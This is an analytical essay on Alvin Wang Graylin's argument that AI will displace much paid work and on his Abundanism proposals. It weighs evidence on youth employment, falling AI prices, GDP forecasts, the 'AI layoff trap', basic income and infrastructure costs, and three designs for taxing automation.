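# Alvin Wang Graylin on AI, job loss and a post-scarcity economy

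## Who Graylin is and what Abundanism means

Alvin Wang Graylin is an American technology executive who now writes about AI policy. Graylin argues that AI will displace much paid work within five to ten years while making many goods very cheap, and that most people will share in this wealth only if governments build new institutions. Abundanism is Graylin's name for both these institutions and the philosophy behind them. It covers income, work and education, and Graylin connects it to an argument for cooperation between the United States and China.

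### Career and main works

Graylin lived in China until age nine, when the family moved to the United States, according to TED Radio Hour's *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (2025). Graylin earned a degree in electrical engineering from the University of Washington, then two master's degrees from MIT, in computer science and in business. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile, *Alvin W. Graylin*, describes more than 35 years of work in the two countries, across AI, chips, immersive computing (virtual and augmented reality) and cybersecurity. Graylin held senior posts at IBM, the chipmaker Intel, the headset maker HTC and the security firm Trend Micro, and founded four startups.

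In the mid-1990s Graylin helped Intel open its first office in China and wrote a 20-page plan for a consumer PC market there. A PC then cost $2,000 or $3,000, and the average Chinese income was $200 or $300 a year. This experience probably helps explain why much of his writing on AI is about how technology reaches ordinary buyers.

Graylin is now a fellow at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which studies the economics of digital technology, and a senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute. The Cipher Brief's *Alvin W. Graylin* also lists a professorship in AI and technology policy at the University of Washington. Graylin's background as an engineer and manager lends some authority to remarks on chips, model prices and Chinese companies, but on growth and employment Graylin mostly relies on economists' research. Some of the technical claims have no source other than Graylin, such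 as the statement to TED Radio Hour that a 1993 Intel project became the basis of all of today's GPUs, the processors that train AI models.

Graylin also has money at stake. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) discloses investments in more than 100 companies and writes, "I am a beneficiary of the AI boom, not a bystander." He presents this as a reason to trust him, since the essay attacks the boom. This is partly fair, but the essay does not name the companies, and young firms that buy AI could profit from the cheap, open models he recommends.

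The main works are:

- *Our Next Reality* (2024), a book with the technologist Louis Rosenberg, which introduced Abundanism.
- "Abundanism" (May 2025), an essay on the philosophy in Graylin's newsletter *Abundanist*.
- "3 possible futures for AI" (November 2025), a TED talk with the journalist Manoush Zomorodi.
- "Beyond Rivalry" (December 2025), a plan for US-China cooperation, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025).
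- *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (April 2026), a study of 51 business deployments of AI, with Elisa Pereira and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.
- *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (May 2026), an essay on American strategy.
- "The AGI Windfall Mirage" (June 2026), an essay on why the first company to build AGI will not get the profit it expects.
- *Virtual Fireside* (August 2026), a question-and-answer exchange on Chinese AI with the newsletter writer Grace Shao, whom Graylin met at a conference in Singapore.

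### The argument from displacement to cooperation

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most human cognitive work. Definitions vary widely, and Graylin's sets a fairly low bar. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, he describes it as intelligence "as smart as the average person", enough to replace people in white-collar jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set a higher bar at TED in April 2025, including a system that keeps learning and can discover new science. Under Graylin's definition, AGI could cause mass job loss without being smarter than every human.

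The whole argument then runs in five steps:

1. AI reaches the level of an average office worker, and within five to ten years firms use it to replace much of their paid staff.
2. Competition pushes down the price of whatever AI helps to produce. In the end consumers get most of the benefit, and the first company to build AGI gets much less than its investors hope.
3. Cheap goods are little use to someone with no income. In the meantime the money goes to the owners of shares, chips and data centers, laid-off workers stop buying, and anger builds until it threatens governments.
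4. Governments therefore have to carry people through the change with income, services and retraining, and a tax on automation can pay for it.
5. A race between the United States and China speeds up the displacement and raises the risk of war, so both countries would do better to cooperate on safety and share the technology.

In the "Windfall" essay, Graylin writes that the AI revolution "could" unfold in five to ten years, whereas the past three industrial revolutions took 80, 60 and 40 years, which gave people time to adapt. The essay gives no calculation behind the five-to-ten-year range. Academic English UK's *3 possible futures for AI* (2026), a teaching sheet on the TED talk, makes the stronger claim that the revolution is "expected to fully play out" in that time. If the change took thirty years, retirements and ordinary job changes would do some of what Graylin wants new institutions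 to do, and the case for hurrying would be weaker. The case for sharing the gains would still hold, because Graylin also writes that the arrival date of AGI makes little difference to what people finally gain from it.

In the TED talk, Graylin makes the same argument through three possible futures named after films. In the "Elysium" future, a few trillionaires own nearly everything, which he told TED Radio Hour is the most likely outcome. In the "Mad Max" future, the AI race leads to a war, perhaps over Taiwan, that becomes nuclear. In the "Star Trek" future, countries share the technology and everyone has enough. Graylin connects the first two in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, where he says that job loss and instability at home make both foreign war and civil war more likely.

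One can accept the first four steps and still doubt the fifth. NPR's technology correspondent, speaking after Graylin on the same radio program, was glad that someone was making the case but saw nothing short of a crisis or near crisis that would push the two governments to cooperate.

### Post-scarcity and the six pillars

A post-scarcity economy can meet everyone's basic needs with little human labor. *Scarcity to Abundance*, a Culture and Code podcast episode with Graylin, presents Abundanism as a model for moving from scarcity to such an economy. A post-scarcity economy could feed, house and treat everyone and still leave some wants unmet, such as apartments by the sea.

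Graylin thinks this economy is within reach because marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is approaching zero for energy, computation "and increasingly matter". There is good evidence for this in computation, if we measure the price of using a model of a given quality. The claim looks premature for energy and matter, and some of Graylin's own figures count against it. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Graylin says that a gigawatt of data centers cost $10 to $12 billion two or three years ago and now costs $45 to $50 billion, so the buildings, chips and power behind the software became much more expensive even as the software became cheaper.

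One more term comes before the list. UBI, or universal basic income, is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. Graylin's version is UBII, universal basic income and infrastructure, which adds services to the cash. It is the third of the six pillars that the "Windfall" essay sets out:

1. Governance with AI as partner: AI advises on policy, as neither master nor servant.
2. Post-monetary value systems: money keeps its role during the transition, then gives way to systems that value time, service and social contribution.
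3. UBII: everyone has a floor of income, housing, healthcare, education and connectivity.
4. Purpose engineering: society builds new sources of meaning for people whose work machines have taken over.
5. Supply and demand 2.0: software matches needs to available capacity, and prices are no longer the only guide.
6. Education as peace technology: everyone gets a personalized education with the help of AI.

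A legislature could vote for parts of the third pillar next year, but the second and fifth assume that energy and intelligence already cost almost nothing. Even then, apartments by the sea would be scarce, and Graylin's outline does not explain how the matching software would choose between two people who want the same one.

The first pillar gives AI the role of a "policy oracle". Graylin argues that biology limits people's ability to foresee consequences, combine knowledge from many fields and set short-term emotion aside. He says AI can fill those gaps, and that an AI that understood the perspectives of all countries and cultures would help to end conflict. In the TED talk, Graylin also opposes "sovereign AI". According to Academic English UK's summary, he argues that a model that learns from one nation's data becomes more biased, so a good model needs the history, languages and cultures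 of the whole world.

Better advice would help most ministries. The hope about conflict is harder to believe, since governments sometimes understand each other well and still want the same territory. I also expect "partner" to be an unstable role.

Graylin's *Playbook* found larger productivity gains in firms where AI acts alone and passes only the difficult cases to people than in firms where people approve each step. A government that worked the same way would leave only the difficult cases to its officials. This also raises the question of who trains the AI. Graylin ends the "Windfall" essay with a warning from Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that the builders of frontier AI cannot settle such questions alone, because their incentives can conflict with the good of humanity. Graylin proposes a shared international laboratory like CERN, the European center for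 particle physics, which would leave these questions to the governments that run it.

Graylin calls personalized teaching for everyone the largest investment in peace that a society can make. The essay gives no evidence for this, and it conflicts with an idea Graylin cites from Peter Turchin, who studies political instability across history. Turchin's idea is that trouble comes when too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions. Graylin lists young graduates "with no first rung on the ladder" among the people whom AI is turning against the system, and more education without more positions could add to their number. A possible reply is that under Abundanism people would stop depending on jobs for status, but then the education pillar works only if the purpose pillar does.

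### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Graylin bases the pillars on a comparison between chimpanzees and bonobos. In his account, the Congo River formed about two million years ago and split one ancestral population. Food was scarce north of the river, where chimpanzees developed male hierarchies and warfare between troops. It was plentiful to the south, where bonobos developed groups in which females lead and members forage together and use sex to settle quarrels. The two species are 99.6% genetically identical, and humans share more than 98.5% of their DNA with both. Graylin concludes that humans are not bound to either pattern. He argues that they built their institutions around scarcity for ten thousand years, and that AI makes the bonobo way of life the economically rational one.

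Much of the description is accurate. Female bonobos form alliances and often outrank males, neighboring groups sometimes feed together peacefully, and field researchers have documented many killings by chimpanzees and almost none by bonobos. But bonobos are more aggressive than their reputation suggests. Maud Mouginot, Martin Surbeck and colleagues followed wild males of both species and reported in *Current Biology* in 2024 that male bonobos were aggressive toward other males about three times as often as male chimpanzees. The chimpanzees more often attacked in groups and more often attacked females. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more. So even if abundance did shape bonobos, they still compete, though less lethally than chimpanzees.

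Abundance may have shaped bonobos, but this is uncertain. A common explanation is that their ancestors had no gorillas to compete with for plants on the forest floor, so females could stay together and form alliances. This is plausible but very hard to test, because bonobos and chimpanzees separated only once. The Congo River is probably much older than the split, in which case a few apes crossed it during a dry period.

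Inheritance is a bigger difficulty. A difference of 0.4% is still more than ten million positions in the genome, and natural selection had over a million years to act on them. Humans would have to change their behavior within a generation or two, with the genes they have. Comparisons within one species are therefore more useful, and two of them lead to different conclusions. At Ngogo in Uganda, a forest rich in fruit supports an unusually large chimpanzee community. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported in 2010 that its males had killed about twenty chimpanzees from other groups over a decade, and that the community then expanded its territory by more than a fifth. Plenty of food did not make them peaceful, and it may have made them more dangerous by supporting so many males.

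The other case gives Graylin more support. In 2004, Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share described a troop of baboons in Kenya whose most aggressive males had died of tuberculosis. The troop became calmer and stayed that way for years, even after new males joined. Primates can evidently change how they treat each other without genetic change. But the troop's membership and habits changed, not its food supply.

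Rich human societies are better evidence than bonobos of whether people will cooperate once goods are cheap, because an analogy between species can show only that hierarchy is not the one way for an ape to live. Graylin quotes the historian Adam Tooze's figure that the top 10% of earners in the United States, one of the richest countries in history, now account for more than 49% of its consumer spending. Wealth there has not spread on its own, which is why Abundanism needs a tax and an income floor as well as cheap goods.

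## Job loss, falling prices and who gains

Graylin's timetable of five to ten years is much shorter than those of earlier industrial revolutions, and it implies very large job losses each year. In *Virtual Fireside*, Graylin puts knowledge work at 60 to 70% of the American workforce. If AI replaced half of that work within ten years, employers would cut about 3% of all American jobs every year, on top of ordinary turnover. Recorded job losses since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are nowhere near that pace, although young people looking for office work are having a harder time.

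### The evidence on jobs

Graylin relies most on *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then followed employment in each group by age. In an earlier version, which Graylin cites, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

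Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap had grown to 19% by June 2026, from 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. The gap is relative, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Employment in their age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, so it fell by 19% relative to those three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed occupations. The fall comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is largest in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI.

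The total effect is also small so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would come to 1.4% of employment, built up over three and a half years. Graylin acknowledges in *Virtual Fireside* that employment across all exposed roles is down only about 0.2% in a year. He adds that employers blamed AI for 13% of American layoffs by early 2026, up from under 1% in 2024, but that much of this is "convenient labeling". His worry is that if firms stop training beginners, they will run short of senior people in a decade.

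Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dispute the timing. They used unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. In the exposed groups, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and leveled off after its release. In a simple model, AI exposure had a large effect after the release, but the effect was no longer significant once they allowed exposed occupations to react differently to interest rates, which had started rising eight months before the release. They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a decline that also began before ChatGPT.

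This is a serious objection to blaming ChatGPT for the whole decline, but it is weaker for recent years. Graduates who never find a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, and the payroll study found a shortage of first jobs. The LinkedIn data cover graduates but end in December 2024, and the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates peaked.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. With their broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. AI probably explains little of the decline before 2024 and a growing part of it since.

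Other studies are similarly mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment, and a British study that found firms exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports slower wage growth in exposed occupations from 2019 to 2023, but the change from the earlier trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

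The latest American figures are weak but do not show mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. One economist quoted in the article points out that the country needs fewer new jobs because its workforce is aging and immigration is lower.

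Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They think most of the shortfall comes from firms not hiring people, and name AI as a possible cause. The estimate depends heavily on the pre-pandemic trend line. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

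Graylin's evidence from inside firms comes from his own research. For *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) interviewed executives about 51 deployments at 41 organizations. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed exceptions, and 30% where a person approved every output. They chose only deployments that had already succeeded and relied mainly on the firms' own figures, so an average firm that buys AI should expect less. They also warn that firms let AI work alone mostly on high-volume tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. Their results suggest that the type of work matters a lot, since claims processing gained 50% under light oversight, while field service gained 80% with a person approving everything.

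Cutting staff was the main outcome in 45% of the deployments. In the others, firms avoided new hiring, moved people to different work or left staffing alone. At one company, a security team of six checked 1,500 alerts a month. With AI, the equivalent of 1.5 people could handle 40,000, and the company moved the rest of the team's time to other security work without laying anyone off. An executive there said AI was replacing "the person you don't need to hire", which fits the payroll data well. Pereira and colleagues think the 45% may be a floor, since firms are still learning what AI can do. That is plausible, but we can't estimate how fast the share will rise from a selected set of 51 successful deployments.

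### The AI layoff trap

Graylin's claim that layoffs will damage the firms that make them comes from *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). In the paper's model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but most of the worker's lost spending would have gone to other firms.

In an example with invented numbers, ten identical firms share a market. Each layoff saves the firm that makes it 30 but reduces the ten firms' combined profit from sales by 50. The firm's share of that loss is 5, so it gains 25 and goes ahead. The other nine lose 45 between them, leaving the group 20 worse off. If every firm makes one layoff, each saves 30 but loses 50, a net loss of 20. A firm cannot avoid a loss by holding back, because it would still lose 45 from the other nine layoffs and would give up its own gain of 25.

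A tax of 45 per layoff stops this. The firm would save 30, lose 5 in sales and pay 45, leaving it 20 worse off. Any tax above 25 would stop this layoff, but a tax of 45 matches the harm to the other nine firms, so it still allows automation that benefits the group. A layoff that saved 60, for example, would go ahead, and the group would gain 10. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Taxes on carbon and tobacco are other examples.

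In the model, *s* is the saving per automated task, *ℓ* is the total loss of demand and *N* is the number of firms. The loss *ℓ* equals the wage, times the share of it that the worker does not recover through a new job or benefits, times the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods. Each firm compares *s* with *ℓ/N*, but the group would do best by comparing *s* with *ℓ*. The correct tax is therefore *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 50 × 9/10 = 45 in the example. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop automating in time, but more competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss.

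Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies:

| Remedy | Does it correct the excess automation? | Why, in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Partly | New jobs restore some of the lost spending, but the problem remains until workers recover all their income |
| UBI | No | Everyone gets the same payment whether or not a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | No | It takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same |
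| Giving workers a share of profits | Partly | Some profit returns as spending, but not all of it |
| Bargaining | No | Firms gain by breaking any agreement with each other, and a deal with a firm's own workers ignores the harm to rivals |
| Automation tax | Yes | The firm pays for the harm to the others |

Graylin correctly reports that only the tax can eliminate the problem, but retraining and profit sharing do reduce it. The conclusion about UBI applies to a flat payment to everyone. Payments aimed at displaced workers would help because they replace lost income directly.

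The basic model assumes one industry, identical firms, a single decision, fixed wages and owners who spend nothing on the industry's goods. Flexible wages and spending by owners shrink the excess but generally don't remove it. More productive AI makes it larger because each firm hopes to take customers from the others.

A less obvious assumption matters more for Graylin. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount however many people they lay off, and the price falls until everything sells. Customers as a group therefore get as many goods as before, and the damage consists of lower revenue and wages. This makes falling prices part of the harm, whereas the rest of Graylin's argument treats them as the main benefit. Both can be true, since cheap goods help people who still have an income, but the model's losses in money overstate the loss in living standards. The model also has no central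 bank, which would normally cut interest rates when spending dropped.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. The sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms. With unemployment at 4.0%, the trap is a reason to prepare a tax, but it doesn't show that one is already overdue.

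### Who gets the AGI windfall

Graylin puts white-collar pay at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide, and says many lab heads and investors expect the first company to build AGI to capture roughly that much. He calls this windfall a mirage. If AI did replace office workers, the firms using it would gain first, from the wages they no longer paid, and then their customers would gain as competition pushed prices down.

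The argument depends on AI models being easy to swap for one another. Five or six labs now have models of similar quality, and a customer can switch at almost no cost. Many Chinese labs also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a June 2026 price comparison, Graylin listed DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens (pieces of words), compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By July, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese and open-weight. Graylin compares the labs to Cisco, which sold equipment for the early internet. Cisco was right about the technology and its revenue kept growing, but its shares fell by more than 85% after March 2000 and took 25 years to recover.

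The evidence for falling prices is good. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The evidence that models are interchangeable is weaker. In the *Playbook*, firms could swap models freely in only 42% of deployments. Developers on OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may care about price more than most customers do. Graylin compares frontier models to Savile Row tailoring and cheap ones to the iPhone, but the iPhone is an awkward choice because Apple earns most of the phone industry's profit while selling a minority of the world's phones.

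Revenue since June supports both sides. Graylin attributed much of Anthropic's growth to a rush to deploy AI agents, which he expected to fade. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was then $44 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). But quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss. OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat for two months at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026).

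Together, the two companies take in about 0.4% of the $30 trillion. Graylin is probably right that no lab will capture most of it, but even 3% would be $900 billion a year, which could make the leading labs extremely profitable. The gains also reach consumers only if the firms using AI compete with each other. The *Playbook* measured productivity inside firms, not the prices their customers paid.

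### Cheap bread and expensive care

Graylin also uses falling prices to argue against Elon Musk, who has said that AI will make American GDP ten times larger in a decade. The argument starts from the identity that nominal GDP, which uses current prices, equals the price level times real output. Graylin writes that if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, competition will cut the price of a loaf from $4 to $0.40, and bread's contribution to GDP will collapse.

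In the bread example, revenue would stay the same, because ten loaves at $0.40 bring in $4, as one loaf did before. Revenue would fall if people bought less than ten times as much bread, which they probably would, since nobody can eat that much more. If sales rose by half, revenue would drop from $4 to $0.60. But customers would then have $3.40 left to spend on other things, so the effect on total GDP depends on what they do with it. It also depends on the central bank, and Graylin expects the Federal Reserve to fight falling prices by expanding the money supply.

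A bigger problem is that economists normally forecast real GDP, which already adjusts for prices. An economy that produced ten times as much of everything would have ten times the real GDP even if prices fell by 90%. Falling prices are therefore no reason to doubt forecasts of fast growth.

Falling prices matter for measuring who benefits. GDP largely misses the value of free goods and of quality improvements that buyers don't pay extra for. Brynjolfsson and four colleagues proposed GDP-B, a companion measure that counts the benefit people get from new and free goods. One way to estimate this benefit is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without a good for a set time. Graylin cites the group's estimate that better smartphone cameras alone add 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in welfare. GDP-B would be a useful addition, but it cannot show whether laid-off workers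 can pay their rent.

Rent and care are difficult for a theory of abundance. Playing a string quartet took four musicians and 40 minutes in 1800 and still does. Wages for such work have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so it becomes relatively more expensive as other goods get cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In *Virtual Fireside*, Graylin accepts that care, housing, education and health will keep getting relatively more expensive, so a family's bills could rise even when intelligence is abundant.

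He answers that displaced workers will move into services and make them more affordable. Some young people may already be doing so. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, employment of home health aides grew fastest among those aged 22 to 25. But more workers lower the price of care mainly by holding down carers' pay, and they do little to lower the price of housing where land is scarce. If care can absorb most displaced workers, AI would also be changing people's jobs more than ending paid work. American prices are still rising. Carbonaro quotes an economist who puts wage growth at 3.0% and inflation near 4%, so the average worker's hourly pay buys less than it did a year ago.

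### Fast displacement and slow growth

Graylin's stronger evidence against Musk is a set of forecasts, but he makes them look more pessimistic than they are. The main forecasts come from an April 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which every group's median forecast was growth of about 2.5% a year through 2030, against a baseline of 1.7%. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year from 2025 to 2050, superforecasters 4.0% and economists 3.5%.

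All three at least double trend growth, although Graylin writes that none does. The 5.3% rate is about three times the baseline. Over 25 years, the baseline rate would make the economy 1.5 times as large, and 5.3% would make it 3.6 times as large, which is still far below Musk's figure.

Graylin also says that Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expect a productivity gain of around 1.5% over a decade. Their 2023 report estimated a gain of just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 16%.

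The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add no more than 0.66% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) over ten years. His estimate is small because he assumes AI will take over just under 5% of tasks in that time. Graylin cannot easily accept this estimate and also expect AI to displace much paid work within the same decade. If firms replaced 10% of paid work with AI and produced as much as before, output per remaining hour would rise by 11%. AI that was barely cheaper than people could displace them with little gain in productivity, but it would not make goods cheap either.

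Low GDP growth is easier to reconcile with mass job loss, because weak demand could leave displaced people idle and hold back total output, but productivity would still jump. Graylin therefore has to give up either the five-to-ten-year timetable or the smallest productivity forecasts, and recent AI progress makes the forecasts look weaker. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", reported 41.3%.

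The economy does not yet reflect these abilities. Jason Furman (November 2026), in "The AI Boom's Two Engines", calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If employers start cutting 3% of jobs a year while output holds steady, productivity will grow by about 3% a year, and that growth should appear in official statistics fairly soon.

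## Income support, a tax on automation and the role of work

If job losses do reach that pace, Graylin wants governments to be ready to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living and to tax automation to help pay for it. He has not said what the guarantee would cost or what the tax rate would be, so only rough estimates are possible.

### What UBII would cover and cost

UBII provides housing, healthcare, education and connectivity as infrastructure, alongside an ordinary basic income. In *Virtual Fireside*, Graylin says the infrastructure "matters more and costs less", but he doesn't explain why.

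The best reason to think it matters more is that giving people cash doesn't by itself add homes or services. City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* makes this point as an objection to UBI: people would spend much of the extra money on housing, health and care, where supply grows slowly, so prices would rise. If every tenant in a city received $10,000 a year and the number of homes stayed the same, landlords could take much of the money by raising rents. A government that built homes would avoid this, if it could find the land.

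Whether the infrastructure costs less than cash depends on the service. Until 2024, a federal program took $30 a month off the internet bills of 23 million American households, at a cost of about $8 billion a year. The same discount for every household would cost about $47 billion. Healthcare costs far more. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on it in 2023, and governments already paid about half, so taking over the rest would cost more than $2 trillion a year before any savings. That is close to the cost of giving people $10,000 a year in cash, which comes to $2.7 trillion for adults alone and $3.4 trillion with children.

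Graylin expects UBII to become "much more viable" as prices fall. But he also expects three of its four services, housing, healthcare and education, to get relatively more expensive. William Baumol, who described the cost disease, had a better argument for affordability. He argued that the productivity growth that makes care relatively expensive also makes society rich enough to pay for it. On this view, taxes on the growing parts of the economy could pay for UBII even if hospitals never got cheaper.

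Graylin gives no total cost for UBII in the "Windfall" essay or *Virtual Fireside*, and nobody else appears to have published one. Cost estimates do exist for narrower plans. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, estimates the cost of insuring workers against disruption from AI. UBII should not be hard to cost, since much of it resembles an existing European welfare state. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that such programs already solve the problem of supporting people without jobs, who are a majority of Americans counting children and retirees.

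### A GI Bill for the AI Age

For the transition, Graylin proposes a "GI Bill for the AI Age" to retrain displaced workers and preserve their dignity. The original GI Bill, passed in 1944, gave returning American soldiers tuition, a living allowance, home loan guarantees and up to a year of unemployment pay. About 7.8 million veterans used it for education or training, including 2.2 million at colleges.

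Graylin says the original GI Bill returned about seven dollars per dollar spent, without giving a source. The figure very likely comes from a 1988 analysis for a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The subcommittee's staff estimated that sending veterans to college cost $7 billion and led to $35.6 billion in extra output and $12.8 billion in extra tax revenue. Adding the two benefits and dividing by the cost gives 6.9. But veterans paid the extra taxes out of their extra income, so this counts the same money twice. Counting only the extra output, the return is about five dollars per dollar spent.

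Five dollars is still excellent, but the figure applies only to college, which fewer than a third of the users attended. The figure also depends on a guess about how many veterans would have gone to college anyway. The economist Marcus Stanley found in 2003 that education gains were largest among veterans from better-off families, who probably needed the least help.

The bigger problem is that there may be no jobs to retrain for. Metatrends' *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)* points out that veterans trained for real jobs in a postwar boom, and argues that workers displaced by AI will have no comparable industry to enter. That objection is strong if automation is complete, but it is weak today because unemployment is low and employers still need care workers. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of American programs that train low-wage workers for particular industries, and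 found lasting earnings gains of well over 10%. These programs screen applicants and choose industries that are hiring, so a mass program would probably do worse. A new GI Bill therefore looks like a good investment in the first years of Graylin's transition, though its value is doubtful in the last years.

### Three ways to tax automation

Graylin's reason for a tax on automation is the AI layoff trap. A UBI supports people who lose their jobs, but it leaves firms with the same incentive to automate too much. He suggests three designs for governments to debate and test.

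Providers would pay a small surcharge per token on commercial AI use, with higher rates for uses that displace more labor. Although tokens are easy to count, their effect on jobs is very hard to measure. The same model can help a nurse write notes or replace a clerk, and the provider often can't tell which.

**A higher tax on data centers.** Governments would tax the construction and operation of data centers at higher rates than ordinary commercial property. This is probably the easiest tax to collect, because data centers are hard to hide. But it is poorly targeted, since a center that runs drug research would pay as much as one that runs automated call centers. Developers can also build in another state or country, and more than 30 American states currently compete for them with tax breaks.

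**A levy on firms with large AI-driven job cuts** would have a rate that rises once the cuts pass a threshold. This is closest to the tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, because it falls on displacement itself. It would be hard to prove that AI caused the cuts, since employers who now find it convenient to blame AI for layoffs would have reason to blame something else. American states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance after layoffs, whatever the cause, and an automation levy could work the same way. But it would miss firms that stop hiring, which is how most of the damage to young workers has happened so far.

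At modest rates, none of these taxes would come close to funding a UBI. Graylin puts American AI investment for 2026 at over $800 billion. A 10% tax on $800 billion, for example, would raise $80 billion a year, or about $235 per American, which is under 3% of the roughly $3 trillion needed for a UBI of $10,000 a year. A 10% surcharge on the current sales of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise only about $12 billion. The levy has a larger potential base. If AI replaced workers who earn a tenth of the $9 trillion paid to American white-collar workers, and firms paid a third of those lost wages as a levy, it would raise $300 billion a year.

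The $3 trillion is a gross cost, which makes UBI look more expensive than it is. A person who receives $10,000 and pays $10,000 more in tax costs the government nothing. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist who studies basic income, estimated in 2017 that a UBI of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would have a gross cost of $3.4 trillion but a net cost of $539 billion. The net cost is so much lower because most people have earnings to tax. In the future Graylin describes, many people wouldn't, so the net cost would rise toward the gross cost.

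A corrective tax also raises less money the better it works. In the example of the ten firms, the tax of 45 raises nothing from the layoff it prevents. Firms pay it only when a layoff saves them enough to go ahead anyway. The lower revenue is fine for retraining, because fewer layoffs also mean fewer people to retrain, but it is a problem for UBII, which goes to everyone and costs about the same however many layoffs the tax prevents.

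Another difficulty is that Graylin expects most daily AI queries to run on users' devices or firms' own servers by 2032. A surcharge on commercial AI services would miss these queries, and a tax on large data centers would miss most of them, so revenue could fall just as job losses peaked. His forecast is about the number of queries, not their value, and long tasks that replace a day of someone's work may well stay in the cloud. Still, of the three taxes, only the levy on job cuts would work equally well wherever the model ran.

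Graylin welcomes this shift and argues that a tax on frontier AI would speed it up by pushing customers toward small, cheap models. He also says the taxes would slow deployment and give the economy time to adapt. They seem unlikely to do much of both, because a firm that replaces its clerks with a free model on its own server pays no surcharge.

A broader tax would be harder to avoid. Greenwood (2025), in *The Digitalist Papers*, summarizes a proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to shift toward consumption taxes as wages shrink, and later toward taxes on AI capital. A consumption tax collects the same amount on a product whether a person, a cloud model or a laptop made it. It would not discourage excessive layoffs, so a government that wanted to do that as well as raise revenue would need two taxes.

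### Owning a share or keeping a job

Supporters of the main alternatives to UBI worry either that people will own too little of the AI economy or that they will have no work in it.

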